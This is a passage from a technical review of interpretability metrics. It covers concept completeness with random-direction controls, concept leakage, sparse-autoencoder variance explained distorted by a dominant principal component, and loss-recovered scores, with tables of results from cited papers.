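| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

With the learned map, random directions look almost complete and the model's own weights look nearly useless, for different reasons. The random directions' 97.6% is expected from the geometry, because their scores separate the classes well and the map has about a million adjustable parameters to connect those scores to the right answers. The map reproduces little beyond the leading class, since its class scores were off by 168 on average.

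The 9.02% must be a failure of training. SURF gets every answer right from the same scores, so the scores contain the necessary information. The learned map can also represent the exact solution. It needs to produce an activation whose products with 101 weight vectors take known values, and the activation's 2,048 free entries are more than enough to satisfy those 101 equations. Kumar and Ahuja attribute the result to the measure's limitations and give no more specific cause.

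The figures in the absolute error row are virtually the same for perfect and random concepts, which suggests that the map had settled on an output that barely depended on its input. This may be because training with the Adam optimiser began with a step size of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default.

Yeh and colleagues define the completeness score using the best possible map, which for the perfect explanation agrees with the model every time. Training the map better should therefore remove the reversal, but it would not lower the random directions' scores. The most defensible form of the objection is that perfect and random concepts would then have nearly equal scores.

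ICE's measure detects random directions. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a class's weight vector is typically about 0.02, so an activation rebuilt from one random direction adds almost nothing to the class's score. But the measure gives random importances a perfect result, because its formula doesn't include importances.

SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but agreement on the top class barely changes when the importances are random, because the top class can stay the same while the probabilities change a lot. Suppose a model gives one class a score of 9 and each of 100 others a score of 0. The top class then has a probability of 0.988. Multiplying every score by 0.1 keeps the same top class, but its probability drops to 0.024 and the distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.96. SURF's perfect score for the perfect explanation is weaker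 evidence than it looks, because its formula matches the layer from which Kumar and Ahuja took that explanation.

### How discovery methods score on SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class. On the same ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Average error in class scores | Distance between probabilities | Same top class |
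|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | NMF | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | NMF, repeated at several layers | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | search for a high completeness score | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | subspaces of several directions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | subspaces, found from image segments | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
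| SAE | sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Even the best method, the sparse autoencoder, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CDISCO, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the fully random directions, whose distance was 0.883. On a second network, VGG11, the sparse autoencoder again had the smallest distance, but that distance was 0.567.

The results on the other two tasks were similar. When a network had to mark attributes of faces as present or absent, only ICE, MCD and the sparse autoencoder did much better than chance. When a network estimated people's ages, the estimates recovered with the sparse autoencoder differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years. The network's own average error was 5.14 years.

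Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. Most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, so they fit images of other classes badly, and SURF counts errors on every class. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD also use a residual that nobody can interpret to make up for what their concepts miss. SURF leaves the residual out because it can't be shown to a user as part of an explanation.

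Some of the low scores come from using importances on the wrong scale, which flattens the probabilities. SURF multiplies each concept score by the concept's importance, as a linear layer would, but ConceptSHAP's importances are shares of recovered accuracy, which Yeh and colleagues never meant as multipliers. Even perfect directions had a distance of 0.862 with random importances. The ConceptSHAP row is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its concepts. The methods also differ in size, since a concept in MCD is a whole subspace and five such concepts can contain many more than five directions.

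As the number of concepts grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved and then fluctuated, while the other methods gained little or got worse on at least one of the errors.

SURF applies only to the final layer. The path from an earlier layer's activations to the class score is not linear, so even a perfect set of concepts may not fit SURF's formula. SURF therefore doesn't cover the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, which Yeh and colleagues used as an example, or the middle layers of a language model, where most sparse autoencoders are used. Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to these layers for future work. In an earlier paper, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) kept the linear form and added the position of each concept in the image. They also searched directly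 for the concepts with the smallest error, which reduced the error by 30% or more compared with previous methods.

### Small sets, coherent concepts and random controls

The simplest reply to the objection is to use few concepts. With 2,048 dimensions and 32 random directions, the bound in *VLG-CBM* allows an error of up to 98% of its starting value, so a good score from so few is harder to get by chance. Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues asked 125 people to pick out concepts in images. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts per image when an explanation had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, and most preferred a limit of 32.

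Short, carefully chosen lists of concepts can work well. Yan and colleagues searched a large pool of attributes generated by GPT-3 and found 32 that gave 60.27% accuracy on the 200 bird species, compared with 64.05% for 400 attributes.

A limit has to apply to the right quantity, though. *VLG-CBM* proposes counting the concepts with nonzero weight for each class and averaging over classes. At five per class, random concepts usually do much worse than real ones. But this doesn't limit the total number of concepts, because each class can use a different five from a large pool. The table compares accuracy at this limit for random concepts, LF-CBM (an earlier method that takes its concepts from a language model) and VLG-CBM (which also uses an object detector to check that the concepts appear in the images).

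| Task and underlying network | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

On the bird dataset with ResNet-18, random concepts score 15 points higher than LF-CBM. VLG-CBM reaches its highest accuracy in the table there, but leads random concepts by only 7 points, compared with 35 on the same dataset with CLIP. Random concepts also score much higher on ImageNet with ResNet-50 than with CLIP. That ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, so its activations already separate the classes, and almost any set of directions will capture that separation.

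These figures strongly support the third reply, which is to report the score of a random set of the same size alongside the real one, using the same layer and recovery map. The random score can also replace chance in the completeness formula. If random directions score 0.80 and the named concepts score 0.85, the result is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, so the named concepts close a quarter of the gap between the random score and 1. Yeh and colleagues did not include random directions in their comparisons.

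They addressed the problem of meaningless concepts with an interpretability constraint, the closeness term in their search. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every activation, so it has low closeness and the search avoids it. The constraint only affects which directions the search finds, so it does not lower the completeness score of directions chosen another way.

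Yeh and colleagues suggest that if the score is very high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. Given the random controls, a simpler explanation is that the map would have done as well with random concepts. Even when concepts are constrained to be interpretable, the recovered accuracy may not come from the property people recognise in a concept's examples, because a concept score can contain more information than the concept's name suggests.

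### Concept leakage

Researchers first studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from the input and then use them to make the final prediction. A person can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong. Most of these models pass on graded concept values, such as a 0.7 probability of "wings", instead of a yes or no. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues showed that these values contain information beyond the concepts when both parts of the model are trained together, and proposed training the concept part first, without training it on the final task.

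Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that this does not solve the problem. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. Neither concept is ever true of these digits, so the probabilities should not help and accuracy should be 50%, but it was 69%.

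The probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, which varies with the image's general shape. The probability closely tracked the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes leakage in the same geometric terms as the random-direction problem, with graded concept values as a projection of the input that preserves some of its structure.

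Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts. Each one recorded which side of a random plane an image fell on, and the task was again to tell odd digits from even, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

A network using the 784 pixels reached 99%. Switching to yes-or-no values reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it, because a hundred meaningless answers still identify an image fairly well.

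Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive. A model with concepts for only two of them should be right 75% of the time, as in the earlier majority vote. When the whole model was trained together, its accuracy exceeded 90%, because the two concept values also contained information about the third quantity. Neither adding an unnamed slot for the missing concept nor forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated helped reliably.

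*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns the idea into a quantity, the information about the label y that the graded values ĉ add to the yes-or-no values c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. In the digit experiment without fours and fives, c never changes, so H(y | c) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Predicting y with 69% accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information about y, all of which is leakage.

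Leakage is hard to spot because it doesn't necessarily lower a model's accuracy and often raises it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore checks whether the learned concepts predict the label better than the true concept labels do. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about something, from a minimal one, which keeps nothing else. The completeness score tests only for sufficiency, and a large enough set of random directions is sufficient but far from minimal.

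Recent papers differ on how much leakage to remove. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits the information flowing from the input into the concepts, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy on both concepts and classes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task, and argues that some leakage is benign, even necessary, when the named concepts leave out something the task requires. This is the case for the model with two concepts out of three, where leakage improves the predictions but makes the explanation worse.

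The scores in a completeness test are graded too. A projection onto a "stripes" direction varies with anything that moves the activation along that direction, and a recovery map can use all of that variation. Recomputing completeness with each concept score reduced to present or absent would show how much of the recovered accuracy depends on the gradations. This test would still need a random control, because a hundred meaningless yes-or-no concepts scored 78.27% on the digits.

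## Fraction of activation variance explained

The second question about a set of concepts, whether the decoder rebuilds the activation, needs no class labels and no trained recovery map. Variance explained answers it by comparing each activation a with its reconstruction â. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

where ā is the mean activation and both averages run over many tokens. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. The denominator is the error of a decoder that ignores the input and always outputs the mean. Such a decoder therefore scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, while a decoder that does worse than the mean gets a negative score.

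### One reconstruction, several scores

Suppose four tokens have activations (8, 1), (8, −1), (8, 0) and (16, 0). Their mean is (10, 0), and their squared distances from it are 5, 5, 4 and 36, totaling 50. A dictionary containing only the direction (1, 0) reconstructs the first number exactly and always gives 0 for the second, so the squared errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0. FVU is 2/50, or 4%, and variance explained is 96%. Small changes to the formula give very different figures for the same reconstruction.

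| Variant | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from the mean, pooled over tokens and dimensions | 1 − 2/50 | 96% |
| Distances from zero instead of the mean | 1 − 2/450 | 99.6% |
| One ratio per token, then the average | 1 − (1/5 + 1/5 + 0 + 0)/4 | 90% |
| One ratio per dimension, then the average | 1 − (0 + 1)/2 | 50% |

The uncentred version measures distances from zero, so it raises a decoder's score for reproducing the mean, which any decoder can store as a constant. A decoder that output (10, 0) for every token would score 89% on this version without using the input. Pooling over tokens gives most of the weight to the outlier (16, 0), which contributes 36 of the 50 units of variance. Averaging per-token scores avoids this, but a token very close to the mean has a tiny denominator and can dominate the average. Averaging per-dimension scores gives the second dimension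 as much weight as the first, though it varies far less.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the variance of the error, summed over dimensions, as the numerator instead of the average squared error. An error that is the same for every token has no variance, so it doesn't lower the score. If the decoder in the example also added 1 to the first number of every token, the usual formula would give 1 − 6/50 = 88%, while theirs would still give 96%, even though a model running on the reconstruction would receive the shifted values. They also rescale every activation to the same length before training, which prevents long activations from dominating the sum. The studies in the rest of this section mostly use the first variant in the table.

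### Sparsity and dictionary size

A map that copies its input scores 100%, so variance explained should be reported with L0, the average number of active features per input. Dictionary size also matters. Delisle and Tan measured four SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google released for its Gemma 2 models.

| Directions in the dictionary | L0 | Variance explained |
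|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 42 | 75.5% |
| 16,384 | 82 | 79.4% |
| 65,536 | 38 | 78.7% |
| 65,536 | 74 | 82.3% |

Doubling L0 increases the variance explained by about 4 percentage points, and quadrupling the dictionary size increases it by about 3. A difference of a few points between two papers' SAEs may therefore come from their settings, even if their methods are equally good.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

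Many language models produce extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention from later tokens almost regardless of content. Delisle and Tan measured the residual stream halfway through ten models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the activation variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most.

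In the four-token example, PC1 is the first number, which accounts for 48 of the 50 units of variance. The dictionary reconstructs PC1 perfectly and captures none of the remaining variance, but it still scores 96%.

The general formula takes a few steps. Split the error a − â into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same is true of a − ā. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then the two denominators are w and 1 − w times the total, and

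FVU = w × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

Training minimises squared error, so an SAE learns to rebuild PC1 almost exactly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along it. Dropping that term leaves

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In the example this gives 4% / 0.04 = 100%, the correct value. On the models Delisle and Tan measured, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%, so anyone who knows w can correct a published figure without retraining.

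For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989 and the factor 1/(1 − w) is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The table gives the figures for nine models, each with 64 scores per token.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
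| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

A model's rank by total variance explained barely predicts its rank in the last column. Qwen's SAEs explain the most total variance but the least of the variance outside PC1. Gemma-2-9B's explain the least total variance, but they capture more of the variance outside PC1 than the SAEs of four models with higher totals.

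Delisle and Tan give a range of 12 to 33% for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, which is much less than PCA leaves with the same number of scores. On GPT-2, the 64 principal components after PC1 left 54% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 36%, and the SAE left 14%. On Qwen the figures were 59%, 47% and 32%, so the SAE's advantage was much smaller.

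Llama-3.1-8B needs PC1 to predict well, which is an argument for counting PC1's variance in the score. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's coefficient with its overall average, the model's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per token. But when they replaced it with its average at each token position, the loss stayed at 2.60. About 97% of the variance in this model therefore depends on little more than a token's position in the text, which can be explained without a dictionary of concepts. Position was not enough in Qwen, where using the average at each position raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44 nats.

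### "Important" features that change from run to run

PC1 also distorts rankings of the learned directions, which Delisle and Tan call features. To measure a feature's importance, they set its score to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They trained several SAEs per model that differed only in random seed, and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

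In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models, the most important features recurred less reliably across runs than features picked at random. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Suppose an activation is (10, 0, 0) and PC1 is the first axis. A single feature (1, 0, 0) with a score of 10 rebuilds it. So do the two features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) with scores of 8.33 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). All three solutions have no error and only one or two active features, but the cosine between any feature in the second solution and any in the third is 0.36.

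Zeroing one feature of a pair weakens PC1 and also adds an error along another axis. If (0.6, 0.8, 0) is removed, the reconstruction becomes (5, −6.67, 0), although the activation was zero along the second axis. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features perpendicular to PC1, one feature at a time, and left PC1 intact. This reproduced 97.5% of the damage from removing the whole features. The features look important largely because removing one leaves the perpendicular parts of the others uncancelled.

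The scores in the two-feature solutions total 16.7, compared with 10 for the single feature. A penalty on the sum of the scores should therefore favour the single feature. Most newer SAEs only limit how many features are active, which does not favour it. Adding the penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%, so checking them would not have revealed the problem or the fix.

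Some of the instability comes from the test itself, because setting a score to zero is a drastic change. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active score with another active score of the same feature. With no correction, 83% of the top 50 then recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

### Removing PC1

Delisle and Tan's main correction removes PC1 from the activations, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds PC1 back before passing the reconstruction to the model. In the models with unstable top features, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models, and the damage from splicing fell by up to 44%.

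Qwen gains so much because, on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of its standard SAE's 64 active features pointed partly along PC1, which left almost nothing to describe the rest of the activation. The correction uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient. When Delisle and Tan cut the SAE from 64 active features to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement and three other models kept 68 to 80% of theirs.

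For an existing SAE, they suggest dropping from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9% of the features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 recur. Dropping features from the ranking does not change the reconstruction, so the variance explained outside PC1 still needs to be reported separately.

Total variance explained can even favour the worse SAE. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that their main directions have similar variance. On Qwen, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, slightly more than removing PC1 did in the same comparison. But it also made the total error 2.4 times as large, so a developer who compared only total variance explained would have rejected it.

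The Gemma models are the least affected. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction, compared with 58% for their dictionaries as a whole. Their total FVU still understated the error outside PC1 by factors of 4.5 and 3.3. The effect also depends on layer depth. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 has only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 features recur. The effect also appears in DINOv2, an image model, where the total FVU was 1.3% and the FVU outside PC1 was 34.3%. Versions of DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens that take over the massive activations, had almost no gap between the two FVUs.

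### What released dictionaries reach

The fraction of variance explained also depends on which tokens the evaluation includes. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur almost entirely at the first token. Leaving that token out cuts the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%.

Variance explained also depends on passage length, because first tokens make up a larger share of shorter passages. Delisle and Tan tested a released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens and found that it explained 97.6%, 93.7% and 88.1% of the variance. Outside the first principal component, variance explained rose slightly with length, from 80.6% to 82.2%.

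Developers of released SAEs often exclude start tokens or normalise activations, which shrinks the gap. The table shows some of Delisle and Tan's measurements on Wikipedia text. They cover Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, and Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection for Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Dictionary | Model and layer | Directions | L0 | Variance explained | Explained outside PC1 |
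|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 95.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 88.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 21 | 84.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen Scope | Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 72.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 68.2% | 67.5% |
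| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 131,072 | 32 | 85.4% | 84.9% |

At the middle layers, current dictionaries leave about 15 to 35% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The rows can't be used to rank the collections because the models, layers and sparsities all differ. Gemma-3-1B is also a very small model, and the OpenAI figures apply to normalised activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary, the unexplained fraction of variance outside PC1 is 1.03 times the unexplained fraction of total variance after normalisation, and 10.9 times in the original activations.

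The Qwen Scope figures leave out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, because its developers removed such tokens from the training data. Including them has erratic effects. At layer 30, with 50 active features, it raises variance explained from 71.6% to 92.6%. At layer 7, it raises FVU to 1.02, which is slightly worse than always outputting the mean.

### Random networks

Even a figure corrected for PC1 does not show whether the dictionary found anything that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 32 active features on each trained model, on copies with weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and on copies with the model's original untrained weights.

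Variance explained was similar for the trained and random networks across sizes and layers. It was often far lower in a control where the trained network received a new random vector for each token instead of the word's usual vector. SAEs therefore cannot compress arbitrary activations well, but the structure they use need not come from training.

One possible source of the sparsity is the text. Suppose the input vectors are already sparse sums of directions, a = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their scores, most of which are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W gives Wa = (WD)z, which has the same scores but new directions, the columns of WD. An SAE can recover those scores even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which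 effect matters more.

Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, the first principal component explains over 92% of the variance after training and about 4% before it. If that was also true in these experiments, the trained networks could easily raise their scores by capturing one direction, and the result is more striking because the untrained networks scored nearly as high without it.

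The features did differ, though. In random networks, most features at every depth fired on one or a few particular tokens, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Variance explained cannot distinguish a dictionary of words from one of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models miss the abstract concepts.

### Random dictionaries and known answers

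Artificial data allows a direct check because the experimenter knows the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity, then counted how many true directions each recovered.

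When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of scores for every token, recovered 99.9%. This shows that the directions could be recovered, so the other three types had found dictionaries that differed from the true one but still fitted the data moderately well.

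In a more realistic version, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all from among the most common. By a rough calculation, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences at these frequencies, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. A dictionary could miss more than half of the concepts and lose almost no explained variance, because each missing concept is so rare.

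A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain nearly all the variance and still match the true pattern of concept use poorly. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built artificial image and caption vectors from known concepts, some shared by both. Every SAE they trained explained at least 99% of the variance. When the shared concepts had the same direction in images and captions, a standard SAE matched the true pattern of concept use with an accuracy of only 0.29. Adding a small training term that encouraged paired images and captions to have similar concept scores raised the accuracy to 0.52.

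The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with them throughout training. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 directions and an L0 of 160, the restricted SAE explained 79% of the variance and the ordinary one 85%. The two also scored similarly on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for the ordinary one) and on how precisely the features could be used to edit the model's behaviour (0.73 and 0.72).

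Korznikov and colleagues describe these baselines as matching full training, but that overstates how well they reconstruct activations. Training the directions freely lowers the unexplained share of variance from 21% to 15%, which removes 29% of the remaining error. The restricted directions are also not fully random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. Still, the result shows that an SAE can explain 79% of the variance with directions that stay close to arbitrary starting points, if it has tens of thousands to choose from and can use 160 at once.

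## Loss recovered when reconstructions replace activations

Variance explained doesn't measure how the later layers use the activation, so a small reconstruction error can still spoil the prediction. Checking whether the model still works requires running it on the rebuilt activation, which is called splicing. Loss recovered turns the result into a score.

### Three runs of the same model

The calculation needs three runs over the same text.

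1. The original run leaves the model alone and gives its ordinary loss, L.
2. The spliced run replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and gives the loss L_splice.
3. The ablated run replaces the activation with a vector that contains no information about the input, usually all zeros, and gives the loss L_abl.

The splice cost is L_splice − L, and

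loss recovered = 1 − (L_splice − L) / (L_abl − L).

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) writes the same quantity as (L_abl − L_splice) / (L_abl − L). A score of 1 means that splicing did not change the average loss, and 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than the uninformative vector. The score can fall below 0 if the reconstruction disrupts the later layers enough to raise the loss above L_abl.

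For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.510 nats per token, which rose by 0.115 when a standard SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations. Suppose ablation raises the loss to 12 nats, about what a model would get by guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.115 / (12 − 2.510) = 98.8%. If ablation raises the loss only to 7 nats, loss recovered is 1 − 0.115 / (7 − 2.510) = 97.4%. The unrecovered share roughly doubles, although the model, the SAE and the 0.115 increase are the same.

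Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, gives a better sense of the damage. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Splicing in the reconstructions raises Qwen's perplexity from 12.3 to 13.8, a 12% increase that doesn't depend on the ablated loss.

### The choice of baseline

Setting the residual stream to zero, known as zero ablation, causes a very high loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue that this lets even a very poor explanation of the model score well. Zero ablation is still common, and both Mendoza-Smith and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use it.

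The main alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the real activation with the average one. This also removes everything specific to the input, but it keeps the constant part that later layers depend on, so it usually raises the loss less and gives a lower score. Bussmann and Leask scored SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small against both baselines in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

| Directions in the dictionary | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
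|---|---|---|
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by the same amount in both columns, so the ratio of the unrecovered shares shows how much one ablation raises the loss relative to the other. At this layer, mean ablation raises it about 70% as much as zero ablation does. At layer 3 of Pythia-410M, the figure is about 80%. The baseline doesn't change how SAEs rank at one layer of one model, but the conversion between baselines varies by layer and model. The choice of tokens used to compute the mean can also matter a great deal, as the earlier test with PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B showed.

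When loss recovered is high, large differences between SAEs can look small. Between the smallest and the largest dictionary in the table, loss recovered rises by only 6.5 points, but the loss added by splicing in the reconstructions falls by about three quarters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of SAE recovered 99.5% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 99.7% after 500 million. Over the same range, its score for avoiding absorption, a fault in which a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a more general one, fell from 0.902 to 0.788. These SAEs also had 1,700 to 1,900 active features per token, which made a nearly perfect loss recovered score easy to reach.

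A ratio of two loss-recovered scores is even more misleading. Mendoza-Smith reports that an SAE for Qwen2.5-3B with 293 times fewer learned decoder values had a loss-recovered score 84% as high as the full version's. If the full version recovered 98%, the small one would recover 82%, and splicing it in would increase the model's loss by about nine times as much.

The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) instead divides the increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions by the model's original loss, so a score of 0 means the loss has doubled. On this scale the Qwen SAE scores 1 − 0.115 / 2.510 = 95.4%. The post warns against comparing such scores across papers without converting them.

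Reporting the splice cost in nats, along with the original loss, avoids these problems. It requires no ablation, and anyone who has an ablated loss can still compute the ratio. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this practice and calls the cost "delta LM loss". It finds that SAEs for MLP outputs (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately) tend to preserve performance better than SAEs for attention outputs. For the residual stream and MLP outputs, the cost does not rise or fall steadily with depth. A splice cost should therefore be reported with the layer, activation type and sparsity.

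### Standard and corrected SAEs on nine models

Delisle and Tan measured how much the loss rises when reconstructions from their standard and PC1-corrected SAEs replace the activations. The table also lists the rise in perplexity that each standard SAE causes.

| Model | Original loss (nats) | Splice cost, standard | Rise in perplexity | Splice cost, corrected | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
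| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19% | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17% | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11% | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 27% | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12% | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9% | 0.084 | 4.7% |
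| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% | 0.078 | 2.8% |

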